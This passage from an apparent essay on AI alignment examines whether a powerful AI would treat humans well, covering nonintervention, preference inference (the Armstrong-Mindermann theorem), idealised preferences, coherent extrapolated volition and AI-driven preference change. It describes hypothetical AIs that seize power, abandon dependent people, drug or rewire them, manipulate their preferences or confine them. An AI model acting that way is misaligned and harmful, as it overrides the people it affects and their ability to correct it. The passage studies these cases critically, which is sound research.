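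Nonintervention makes even less sense for a small child. A baby will starve if nobody may cross the boundary around it, and drawing the boundary around the family instead leaves the baby at the mercy of its parents. It is also impossible to raise a child without influencing what it will want. Leaving others alone works best when they can already run their own lives, and people disagree about whether humanity could do so from a superintelligence's point of view. Soares's worry about giving people power before wisdom suggests that it might not.

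When a helper leaves, the people who depend on it also don't return to how they were before it came. One critic of boundaries imagined an AI that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to, then stops and lets them die, without ever crossing anyone's boundary. A defender replied that if the AI had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be a kind of theft. This reply works only if there was an agreement, and an AI that had seized power might never have made one.

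### The dispute over wild animals

Humans already have great power over beings that can't resist them, and philosophers disagree about whether we should leave those beings alone. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that wild animals are entitled to something like national sovereignty, and that humans should stop expanding into their territory and polluting it. In their view, people may still help wild animals, for instance by vaccinating them against a deadly epidemic, but not in ways that would transform how they live. Donaldson and Kymlicka would oppose ending mass starvation by altering food chains, even if people could do it harmlessly by supplying food and contraceptives.

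Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, replies that their picture of nature is far too optimistic. In a stable population, only one offspring per parent survives on average. If a pair of fish produces a million eggs, nearly all the young that hatch will starve or be eaten. Most animals reproduce in a similar way, so Horta concludes that most sentient lives in the wild are short and contain much more suffering than enjoyment. An animal that dies soon after birth gets little benefit from its autonomy. He compares wild animal communities to failed states, and since they were never in good condition, there is nothing to restore.

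Horta also appeals to informed preferences. A trapped animal may fight its rescuers, but it would accept their help if it understood what they were doing. If informed preferences justify feeding one starving animal, Horta sees no plausible account of them that would rule out feeding the whole population. This argument leads in a few steps from a small kindness to redesigning nature, and it is very close to Yudkowsky's reasoning about Fred and the diamond.

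In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that overriding someone's resistance is acceptable when it is brief and leaves them free afterwards, as when we pull a drunk away from a cliff. But to end predation, people would have to permanently separate species, feed them and manage their breeding, which would turn nature into a zoo. Captive wild animals still attack their keepers or try to escape after years of human management, so we can't dismiss their resistance as momentary fear. Donaldson and Kymlicka add that safety isn't all that matters. Murder rates are almost a hundred times higher in some countries than in others, but nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make Hondurans safer.

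They concede that many animals with huge broods have little chance of a flourishing life in the wild. Their case for leaving those animals alone therefore depends largely on how clumsy human intervention is and how much it would harm others. A superintelligence might be able to prevent a disease or a famine without caging anyone, so this part of their argument would give it less reason to hold back. The comparison with Honduras would still apply, since it concerns people's interest in living in their own way even if others could make them safer.

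Like the conservationists in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, Horta would edit nature if he could. But he would transform animals' world because he takes their suffering seriously, not because he wants prettier animals or puts his own interests ahead of theirs. The parallel is weaker for humans, because most humans live long enough to have plans and can say what help they want.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a community. Horta says that predators and their prey no more form a community than warring armies do. Donaldson and Kymlicka think he should start with interests instead. They see sovereignty as a tool for protecting important interests from standard threats, such as conquest and colonisation, so people should draw its borders wherever they protect those interests best. They choose whole habitats because the animals living there, including those that eat one another,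 all depend on the same place. Critch hopes to find boundaries without first asking what anyone prefers, but Donaldson and Kymlicka have to know which interests matter before they can draw theirs.

### Whether the problem has gone away

Nonintervention mostly shifts the problem of underdefinition to other questions, though it also seems to make the problem smaller. An AI that leaves people alone doesn't need a theory of what each of them wants, but it does need to decide whose boundary to respect, how far out that boundary lies, how much to provide, and which offers count as interference. Mistakes can be fatal. For example, an AI that draws the boundary at the skin could kill people by taking the sun. But many different answers would let people live and govern themselves, whereas a small error in a goal that an AI pursues as hard as it can may produce almost any outcome.

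This view supports Christiano's hope for survival more than it answers Soares's demand that things go well by people's own values. Nonintervention protects people from an AI's misguided attempts to help, but it also rules out help that would benefit them. Under strict nonintervention, the AI must ignore someone inside the boundary who asks for a cure, which few people would call kind. If the AI does respond, it has to work out whether the person understands what they are asking for and, if not, whether they would still want it if they did.

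## Which of a person's preferences count

Before an AI can respond to what people want, it has to work out what that is, and people often give conflicting evidence. Ruth sincerely says she wants to quit smoking but buys cigarettes every morning. If she were fully informed, she would instead switch to nicotine patches, because the smoke does most of the damage and the nicotine helps her concentrate.

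A helper who goes by Ruth's stated preference will try to end her smoking, and the surest way is to stop anyone from selling her cigarettes. A helper who goes by her revealed preference will leave a packet on her doorstep. On a hedonic reading, only how her life feels to her matters, so the best thing might be a drug that keeps her permanently content. Ruth also wishes she didn't want cigarettes, which is a second-order preference, or a preference about her own preferences. A helper who cares most about that will remove the craving while she sleeps. Her idealised preference is for someone to offer her patches and let her decide.

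The scores below are invented. They run from 0, for an outcome as bad as death, to 10, for the best option on the list.

| What the helper does | Stated | Revealed | Hedonic | Second-order | Idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops anyone selling her cigarettes | 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Brings her a packet every morning | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Keeps her on a drug that makes her content | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
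| Removes her craving while she sleeps | 9 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Offers patches, which she can refuse | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Leaves her alone | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Kills her painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each reading of Ruth's preferences implies a different best outcome. This rarely causes problems for her friends, who can nag her or drive her to a clinic but can't close every shop or rewire her brain. The outcomes differ much more when the helper is powerful enough to carry out any of the readings in full.

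### Why watching Ruth doesn't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an AI can't find the right column by studying Ruth's behaviour alone, however closely.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward, *R*, gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. The planner, *p*, turns a reward into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, bias and foolishness. Behaviour, written π, is what the person would do in each situation, so π = *p*(*R*). They assume that the observer knows π perfectly, which is far more than anyone could learn by watching. Ruth's answers to questions are part of her behaviour, so the observer knows everything she would say. The observer then has to recover *p* and *R*.

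This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name them. They could be 3 and 4, but they could also be 1 and 12, or −3 and −4. Several explanations fit Ruth's behaviour equally well:

- She is perfectly rational. Her reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, so she wants to buy cigarettes and also wants to say that she would like to quit.
- She is perfectly anti-rational and always chooses the action with the lowest reward. Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.
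- She wants nothing. Every action has a reward of 0, and her planner would produce the same behaviour whatever the reward was.
- She values her health but is bad at resisting a cigarette that is close at hand.

The last explanation, which most people would choose, has an opposite that fits just as well. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward as *p* would treat its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. If the sensible explanation is that Ruth looks before crossing the road because she wants to live, the opposite is that she wants a car to hit her and goes about it the wrong way every time. Further observation can't rule out the opposite explanation, because both predict the same behaviour in every situation.

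Scientists who face several theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any program that produces a planner and a reward needs only a few more instructions to apply one to the other and so produce the behaviour. If *c* is the length of those instructions, then

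*K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*.

The first three explanations on the list can be built from the behaviour just as easily. "She wants to do whatever she does" adds very little to a full description of what she does. If *D* is one of these explanations, then *K*(*D*) ≤ *K*(π) + *c*, and so

*K*(*D*) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + 2*c*

for every explanation that fits. The silly explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The opposite of the sensible explanation is also about as simple as the sensible one, since it adds only two minus signs.

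The argument requires *c* to be small, and its size depends on the programming language. Somebody could rig a language so that the right answer was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann think that *c* will be small in any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. A sensible account of Ruth has to record which of her actions are mistakes and how bad each one is, and her behaviour doesn't contain that information. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. Anyone who calls this a bias has to decide how much of each price was a mistake. People in different cultures make such judgements differently, and even one person's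 view of their own values can change with the order in which an interviewer asks about them.

A helper that makes no further assumptions could do great harm. Whatever it does, under some reward consistent with Ruth's behaviour, its mistake is at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

This supports Soares's claim that "satisfy their preferences" is underdefined. Even a superintelligence that could predict everything Ruth will ever do couldn't determine from her behaviour alone which column to use. But the theorem doesn't make an absurd choice likely. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, because they largely agree when they interpret one another. An AI trained on human writing will have learned those assumptions, at least as facts about how humans think. The theorem doesn't bear on whether the AI would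 rely on those assumptions when deciding how to treat Ruth.

### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann call these shared beliefs normative assumptions, and much of the research on inferring preferences tries out different ones. Most methods for training AI systems on human feedback use a crude one, the revealed reading with some allowance for error. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), they assume that people's choices reflect their true preferences, and treat systematic biases as flaws in the data.

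Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used a smoker like Ruth to explain the problem. If someone repeatedly fails to do what she would prefer, an observer who allows only for random error will conclude that she doesn't prefer it. They assumed instead that people discount the future hyperbolically, for example by dividing the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. With this formula, $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so a person takes $100 today. But $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23 and $110 in 31 days about $3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind on the thirtieth day.

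Their program used this assumption to interpret a simulated person who walked to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. It gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a program without the assumption inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. People who saw a similar walk, in which someone set out for the café but ended up in the doughnut shop, also thought temptation was the best explanation.

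The assumption also explains how Ruth can be sincere. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker who can either go through the hardship of quitting or die painfully later. If she is naive about her impatience, she makes a new plan at every moment, so she can sincerely intend to quit today and still not do it tomorrow. Evans and colleagues count what a person would choose without discounting as her real preference, and *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that an adviser could properly correct such inconsistencies. Both positions are reasonable, but someone could accept all the same facts and still think Ruth's wishes at the shop counter matter most.

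Small errors in an assumption like this can lead to large errors about what a person wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They showed that an observer who is even slightly wrong about how steeply a person discounts the future can, in the worst case, infer a reward about 0.5 away from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated. They also found that some common assumptions tolerate several other kinds of error, and leave little ambiguity as long as the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment where it watched the person. There is no such guarantee in a new environment, such as a world that a superintelligence had rebuilt.

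Under other assumptions, an observer can learn less about a person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who knows only that a person is learning from her mistakes well enough to have no regret in the long run. The observer can find out which action she likes best in each situation, but generally not how she ranks the rest. If cigarettes disappeared, the observer wouldn't know whether Ruth would prefer patches or chewing gum. Inference is easier when a person's aim is already clear. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis player who is serving and wants to win the game, so her choices can show what she believes. An observer can't assume it knows Ruth's aim in the same way.

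An AI might also examine a person's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently although only one unlikely pair of cards would let him beat her. She calls. She may want to win his money and believe the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe his confidence means he has the cards. Her call fits both of these opposite aims, but her reasoning would be different in each case. A superintelligence that could read her reasoning would know far more about her than her actions reveal. It would still need to decide what brain activity means, and in Ruth's case whether a certain pattern is a wish or only an urge.

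*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, favours assuming that people make fairly sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. An observer who assumes this gives more weight to decisions that someone has thought about for longer, so Ruth's considered wish to quit would count for more than the packet she buys on her way to work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found, because the observer interprets people as trying to act for reasons and does not look for the shortest description of them.

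They also doubt that people always have a complete set of preferences. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she would risk severe poverty and a richer one without political freedom might be unable to rank them. She needn't think them equally good, because then an extra $100 would tip the balance, and often it wouldn't. Ruth might be similarly unable to rank ten more years of life against the daily cigarette break at which she made most of her friends. On this view, people construct many of their preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose, so Ruth sometimes wouldn't yet have an exact ranking to give an AI that demanded one.

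Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. This seems a sensible aim for developers, but it is less useful for predicting what a misaligned superintelligence would do, because such a system would have no assigned role and the people affected could not negotiate its standards.

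### What a better-informed Ruth would want

Idealising Ruth's preferences seems to offer a solution, because it corrects her mistakes from her own point of view. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed an influential version of this idea in 1986. On his account, what is good for a person is roughly what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without error.

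The adviser in this account advises someone unlike herself. A fully informed Ruth would not need a leaflet about patches, since she would already know what was in it, but she would want the actual Ruth to read one. She might also know that the actual Ruth gives up whenever anyone lectures her, and so recommend saying nothing until spring.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that no adviser could be informed enough. To compare the lives open to her, Ruth would need to know what each is like from the inside, and a written report can't convey that to someone who has never lived anything similar. If she instead lived them one after another, each life would change how she experienced the next. After forty years as a marathon runner, for example, she could no longer discover what it is like to take up running for the first time. She could forget each life before beginning another, but she would eventually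 have to remember them all at once to compare them. Sobel doubted that her judgement then would deserve any special authority.

Connie Rosati took the objection further in 1995. What some lives are like depends partly on the character of the person living them. A devout nun and a restless sceptic would experience the same convent differently, and no one can have both characters at once. An adviser with a character of her own would judge every other life from outside, while one without a character would hardly be Ruth, and the actual Ruth could reasonably ask why she should listen to such an adviser.

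These objections are strongest against the idea that there is a single best life for Ruth that an AI could calculate and give her. They matter much less for her choice between cigarettes and patches. Knowing about the damage to her lungs and having worn a patch for a month would probably be enough for that choice, and she needn't find out what it is like to be a nun. Christiano's hope for survival needs only this modest idealisation, while Soares's standard, that things go well by people's extrapolated values, seems to need much more.

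The result of even modest idealisation can depend on how a person learns the facts. Suppose Ruth first sees a scan of her own lungs and then hears about her grandmother, who smoked until she was ninety. She may treat her grandmother as a lucky exception. If she hears about her grandmother first, she may treat the scan as one more scare. Ten facts can be presented in 3,628,800 orders, and a helper can present each one as a number, a story or an experience. Philosophers who speak of "full information" usually mean that the person ends up with all the facts, but this doesn't ensure that she would reach the same conclusion however she learned them. If her conclusion does depend on how she learns them, an AI that decides how to inform her is partly choosing that conclusion.

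### What coherent extrapolated volition adds

Yudkowsky anticipated some of this in his account of CEV. He used "spread" for how unpredictable the result of extrapolating someone is, and "muddle" for how much the person's wishes contradict one another. An AI should be more reluctant to act when either is large. If 95% of the ways Ruth could become better informed led her to want patches, an AI could act on that with some confidence. If half of them led her back to cigarettes, the AI would have no clear volition to act on and should leave the decision to her.

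This is better than trusting one route, but someone still has to decide which routes are fair and how much agreement is enough. The 95% might also be 60% if the AI counted stories as well as statistics. CEV includes the wish to be a better person as well as the wish to know more, so Ruth's second-order preferences affect who she becomes during the extrapolation. If the AI gave them a lot of weight early on, it would be consulting a different Ruth by the end.

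CEV also has to combine different people's preferences. Suppose Ruth would like to smoke indoors and her flatmate would hate it. One might give Ruth's enjoyment a value of 2 and her flatmate's annoyance a value of −5, and conclude that Ruth should smoke on the balcony. But multiplying all of Ruth's numbers by three wouldn't change her preferences or anything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call this harmless when an AI serves only one person. With two people it changes the answer, because Ruth's 6 now outweighs her flatmate's 5. More information won't fix this, since even if both were fully informed, there would still be no common unit for measuring how much each of them cares.

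Under CEV, the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. This avoids having to add up people's feelings, but only on questions where hardly anyone disagrees. The AI still needs a rule for all other questions, and if that rule is to do nothing, whoever already has the advantage keeps it, as Ruth does in the flat because she can light a cigarette. Yudkowsky's proposal also leaves someone to decide whose volition the AI should extrapolate and how many dissenters are enough to stop it from acting.

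*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* has other objections to adding up preferences. The result may not reflect what is good for people or what they could accept, and working out the best outcome may be intractable. People also have reason to exaggerate their preferences. This would be less of a problem for a superintelligence that could read minds, but the other problems would remain. Incomplete preferences are a further complication, though perhaps not a fatal one. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) develop a theory of fair social choice for this case, which suggests that an AI could compare some outcomes fairly without first making up preferences to fill every gap.

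### Options that are good under most readings

A commenter in the 2024 thread that reprinted the exchange gave what is probably the strongest reply to these arguments. The commenter allowed that the idea of a weak agent's preferences might not hold up under scrutiny, as Habryka predicted. With fish, for example, one could argue about whether to maximise their pleasure, keep them in surroundings like their natural habitat, or cross their boundaries as little as possible. But the commenter argued that one could probably find an action that was, by all three measures, better than killing them.

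The table shows this for Ruth. Offering her patches never scores below 6, though it isn't the top option on most readings. It also scores at least as high as leaving her alone on every reading, because she can refuse the offer and carry on as before. With the five readings weighted equally, the offer averages 7.4, compared with 6.6 for removing her craving and 4.8 for leaving her alone. An AI that was unsure which reading was right, or that cared a little about each, could treat her fairly well without first solving the philosophical problem.

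Being better than death is a much lower standard. Five of the six other options meet it on every reading, including closing the shops to Ruth and altering her brain while she sleeps. Only the drug fails, because an informed Ruth would think it as bad as dying. The reply therefore supports the hope that people would survive much more strongly than the hope that an AI would treat them as they would like.

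It also assumes that the AI considers more than one reading. An AI that cared only about how Ruth's life felt would give her the drug, even though another option did well on every reading. Unequal weights can have a similar effect. If the hedonic reading has more than about 56% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the AI removes her craving without asking. Above about 64%, it drugs her. The commenter thought that a mind could have a rule against horrifying everyone else for a trivial gain, and saw no reason why competition would eliminate such a rule. An AI with that rule would have a reason to check the other readings, but this is an extra assumption about its motives.

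A superintelligence could also add rows to the table. Suppose it invented a state of bliss that scored 40 on the hedonic reading and 0 on all the others. The average would be 8, enough to beat the patches. The AI could avoid this by judging each option by its worst score, which would still favour the patches. But under that rule, a low score on one reading can rule out an option even if that reading is implausible. If the AI considered it possible that Ruth wants the opposite of everything she seems to want, any option that was better than death on the ordinary reading would be worse than death on the reversed one. The AI would have to rule out the reversed reading first, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't do that by observing her behaviour or by favouring simpler explanations.

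An AI trained on human writing would probably dismiss the perverse reading as readily as people do. A more realistic problem is that some serious readings may not rank death as the worst outcome. Sobel worried that a fully informed adviser might see her actual self's limited life much as a healthy person sees life after severe brain damage, and conclude that this self would be better off dead. The fish are a doubtful case for the same reason. If Horta is right that most animals with huge broods suffer more than they enjoy, painlessly killing a young fish could score higher on the hedonic measure than leaving it in its natural habitat. Moving it to a sheltered pond with plenty of food might score higher than either, but the AI would have to want to build the pond.

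## What happens when preferences change as they are satisfied

Christiano's ordinary helper asks people what they think of its plan and tries something else if they dislike it. In the comments under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares replied that he had a different failure in mind. He pictured creatures whose preferences aren't very consistent and who "endorse each step of the chain" but end up somewhere they would have rejected if anyone had extrapolated their volition before the help began.

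Christiano's test is whether the recipients would consider the outcome as bad as death. If the help changes them, the test can give two answers, because the people at the end of the process may be content with an outcome that would have horrified the people at the start. Christiano didn't say whose opinion he meant.

### Approving every step

Suppose a widower, Daniel, lets an AI dull his grief a little so that he can sleep. It works, so a month later he lets the AI dull his grief a little more, and then his worry about his daughter. Each change leaves him slightly less attached to other people, and he gets used to it before the AI offers another.

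Suppose each change brings him calm worth 2 and a loss of 1, by the standards he has at the time. Every offer is then a net gain of 1, so he never has a reason to refuse. But by the standards he started with, the total loss grows with the square of the distance he has moved, so after *n* changes he has gained 2*n* and lost *n*². After two changes he is no better off than when he began, and the third makes him worse off. After fifty he has gained 100 and lost 2,500, and he doesn't mind that his daughter's calls now bore him.

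The AI never lied to Daniel or ignored an objection. He kept agreeing because his standards changed as he did. If they had stayed the same, he would have refused the second change because it would have lowered his net gain from 1 to 0.

### The baby and the teenager

Soares also asked about an AI that tries to satisfy a baby's preferences: "Does it have the baby age?" A baby wants milk, warmth and somebody to hold it. It doesn't want to learn to read, and growing up will replace nearly everything it does want. An AI that satisfied its present preferences as fully as possible might keep it a baby forever. The AI can't settle the question by asking, because a baby can neither agree to adulthood nor object to it. Parents take it for granted that babies should grow up, but that assumption doesn't come from the baby's preferences.

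His other example was people who get power before wisdom. Many teenagers have foolish philosophies, he wrote, and some might commit to them permanently if they could. A fifteen-year-old boy whose girlfriend has just left him might decide that love is a weakness and ask an AI to remove his capacity for it. The boy isn't objecting, so a helper that stops only when someone objects would go ahead.

A helper can also care about how others would want to reflect, which works for people who have some idea of how they ought to change their minds. The boy may believe, when he is calmer, that nobody should make permanent decisions while miserable, and a helper could hold him to that. But his ideas about reflection could also be part of the foolish philosophy, and he might ask the AI to make sure no one ever talks him out of it. The baby has no ideas about reflection, so the helper has to supply them,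 and an AI might supply very strange ones.

### Two rules for a person who changes

*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, a forum post, suggests that niceness may come more naturally to minds than Soares believes. People constantly simulate one another, and they often enjoy doing what they expect will fulfil someone else's preferences, even a stranger's. An AI that could simulate people well would already have most of what it needs for a similar drive.

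A commenter agreed that an AI of about human ability might be nice by default, but warned that "fulfil people's preferences" could turn into either of two rules. Let *x*ₜ be what happens to a person at time *t*, *P*ₜ the preferences she has then, and *F* how well the one fulfils the other. An AI could maximise

Σ *F*(*x*ₜ, *P*₀),

which judges her whole future by the preferences she has now, or

Σ *F*(*x*ₜ, *P*ₜ),

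which judges each moment by the preferences she has at that moment. A weak AI following either rule would look just like a nice person, because it could do little to change what anyone wants or to prevent a change. A powerful AI with the first rule would lock in people's present preferences, including the terrible ones. With the second, it would have a reason to turn people into beings that are easy to please. The commenter imagined a population that values suffering for the glory of its overlord.

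Take Lena, who is twenty and loves playing the cello. If nobody interferes, she will play for ten years, lose interest and become a doctor. The table gives invented ratings, out of 10, for her second decade. The first decade is the same in every case and scores 9 under both rules.

| What the AI does | Lena's second decade | Rated by her preferences at twenty (*P*₀) | Rated by her preferences at the time (*P*ₜ) |
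|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | She practises medicine | 3 | 7 |
| Makes her go on playing | She plays the cello and wishes she were a doctor | 9 | 2 |
| Stops her from losing interest | She plays the cello and loves it | 9 | 9 |
| Gives her a passion for counting tiles | She counts tiles | 0 | 10 |
| Finds her a hospital with an orchestra | She practises medicine and plays at weekends | 5 | 8 |

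An AI using the *P*₀ rule will keep Lena at the cello, for a total of 18. Whether she still enjoys playing doesn't change the score, because the rule counts only her preferences at twenty. An AI using the *P*ₜ rule will have her count tiles, for a total of 19.

The natural fix is to let the AI act only if both the twenty-year-old Lena and the Lena its action produces rate the result at least as highly as being left alone. The earlier Lena blocks the tiles, which she rates at 0, against 3 for medicine. The later Lena blocks the forced cello playing, which she rates at 2, against 7 for medicine. Both approve of the hospital with an orchestra.

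But they also approve of stopping her from losing interest, because the later Lena is then still a cellist and glad to be one. The rule blocks this only if Lena at twenty already wants to be free to change her mind, and wants it enough to rate a life without that freedom below 3. Replying to the commenter, the post's author similarly suggested that a truly nice agent would take into account that people often want their preferences to keep evolving and want to resolve painful contradictions among them. That would protect Lena if she has such a wish, but the baby has none, so almost any upbringing would pass the test as long as the resulting adult approved of it.

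### Desires made in order to be satisfied

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes an offer that fits the *P*ₜ rule almost perfectly. He will inject you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful, but that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire becomes painful only if you don't satisfy it within an hour, and he will give you ample supplies. You would rather not be an addict, and you will always regret becoming one, but these preferences are fairly mild. If satisfying the morning's desire counts for 10 and your dislike of being addicted counts for −2 a day, you gain a net 8 every day. Parfit finds it implausible that this makes your life better.

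Derek Parfit considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. This can't be right because someone in agony would prefer not to have the desire for it to stop, and the agony is still bad. He instead proposes counting only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of a life considered as a whole. Someone injected with an addictive drug, for example, would globally prefer not to be addicted, both before the injection and after it.

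This gives the right answer about the drug partly because the drug doesn't remove your regret. An AI could design a drug that removed the regret too, and your later global preference would then be to keep taking it. Your earlier global preference would still be against taking it, so your earlier and later selves would disagree in the same way as the two Lenas.

Parfit also shows that being glad about an outcome afterwards is little proof that it was the better one. He could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he wouldn't regret either choice. If a lack of regret showed that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. That seems fair for a play and a party, but an AI that used this comparison would have a reason to make people extremely glad about whatever it did to them.

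The philosopher Christoph Fehige would deny that the drug does any good. He holds that creating an extra preference and satisfying it does no good, and that only frustrated preferences count. On this view, the addict simply loses 2 a day. But an AI that adopted this principle might teach people resignation, because the surest way to avoid frustration is to want very little.

People often teach themselves to want less. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes adaptive preferences as preferences people form in response to their circumstances, typically by scaling back their desires to what is probable or at least possible. Jon Elster's example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If all that matters is what the fox wants, keeping him away from the grapes does him no harm, but he thinks they are sour only because he is sure he won't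 get any. Elster complained that such preferences aren't autonomous. Martha Nussbaum was more worried about what people in bad conditions learn to put up with. She describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water but showed no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently.

*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), by Donald Bruckner, replies that many of these preferences are rational, and that we can tell which ones by how the person herself appraises them. A climber who loses a leg and comes to love chess may be wholeheartedly glad of the change, and it would be insulting to tell her that she only thinks she likes chess. The reply is convincing in a case like hers, where nobody caused the loss in order to change what she wanted. It is less reassuring when the same agent causes the loss and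 asks for the appraisal. If an AI took over and confined people to a small part of the solar system, they might raise children who sincerely don't want the rest of it and who would approve if the AI asked them.

An AI could also weaken a person's ability to reconsider a preference without changing the preference itself. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI delegate could faithfully pursue someone's stated objective while gradually narrowing her capacity to revise it. Lena's AI might leave her love of the cello unchanged but book so many concerts that she never meets a doctor.

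### Changes that nobody can judge in advance

For some changes, the earlier self's approval is hard to interpret even when she gives it freely. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned any other way, and also change what she cares about. Her main real-life example is having a child. She also imagines that you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and tell you it is marvellous, but they now have a vampire's tastes. You can't find out what it is like without becoming one, and by then you will have those tastes too.

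A rule that requires the earlier self's informed approval would forbid becoming a parent as well as becoming a vampire. If the rule accepts an uninformed guess instead, the AI's description of the experience may determine the person's answer, and the AI can describe it however it likes.

Richard Pettigrew holds that a rational choice should maximise a weighted combination of what a person's past, present and future selves value, so the selves don't need to agree. If we leave out the option of stopping Lena from losing interest, and give equal weight to her preferences at twenty and at the time, her second decade scores 6.5 at the hospital with an orchestra and 5 if she counts tiles. This is a sensible compromise for someone planning her own career, but an AI could defeat it by making the later desire stronger. If it could give Lena a passion for tiles that rated 14 on the same scale, counting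 them would average 7. The AI could also stop her interest from fading, which would average 9 without making any desire stronger.

### When an AI can alter the reward

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into a general mathematical form. In the usual model of an AI that makes decisions, each action *a* moves the world from one state *s* to another, and a fixed reward function scores every move. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The AI's action can change both at once, with probability

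*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*).

Each state of mind θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another.

In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first time an AI shows him some, he scores the experience at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later showing at +100. Under the *P*ₜ rule, the AI adds up his scores as they come in, so its total is zero after the second showing and positive from the third. Under the *P*₀ rule, an AI that meets Bob before his conversion won't show him any conspiracy theories. If it meets him afterwards, it will keep him a conspiracy theorist and convert him again if he recovers.

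The *P*₀ rule can even turn a person against the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example Carroll and colleagues borrow from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and keeps encouraging him after he does and hates the life.

If the AI manipulated Bob, that may be a reason to discount his later opinion, but the numbers alone don't show whether its influence was manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence looks desirable, such as one where Bob is an alcoholic who dreads treatment and is grateful for it ever after.

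They also prove that, in a simple class of cases, an AI following the *P*ₜ rule will always change someone if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best average available without it. Suppose that converting a man makes him miserable for a thousand days, at −1 a day, and that his score is then 1 higher each day than it would have been. The gains make up for the losses after two thousand days, so an AI planning for the next million years would convert him. Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem. An AI that looks only one step ahead may give people clickbait, because it doesn't account for the later damage to their trust.

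Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria for what an AI should aim at when preferences change. The *P*₀ and *P*ₜ rules are two of them. A third uses the person's final verdict on everything that happened, which leaves the AI free to shape that verdict. Another uses the preferences the person would have developed if the AI had done nothing, which gives up any chance of improving on them and can still lead Derek to write poetry. A stricter version forbids the AI to alter how anyone's preferences develop, which in most of the examples permits only inaction. They place coherent extrapolated volition among the criteria that treat one set of preferences as correct. Somebody has to decide which set that is, and serving it can still change the person into someone who doesn't share it.

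Their most cautious criterion lets an AI act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate its behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. This finally stops the AI from preserving Lena's love of the cello, because the doctor she would otherwise have become would object. But the AI could also turn Lena into the tile-counter, who might slightly prefer an ordinary medical career to the hospital with an orchestra, because rehearsals would take her away from the long tiled corridors. Her objection would be enough to rule out that hospital. The more an AI can do to people's minds, the more possible selves it has to satisfy, so a superintelligence that followed this criterion could hardly do anything.

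Each of the eight criteria either permits influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that the AI is often useless. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. Christiano could make the same argument. But people usually can't do much to alter the minds of those they help, and when a friend makes a bad decision for someone, that person can usually still complain about it later.

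### Limits on influence

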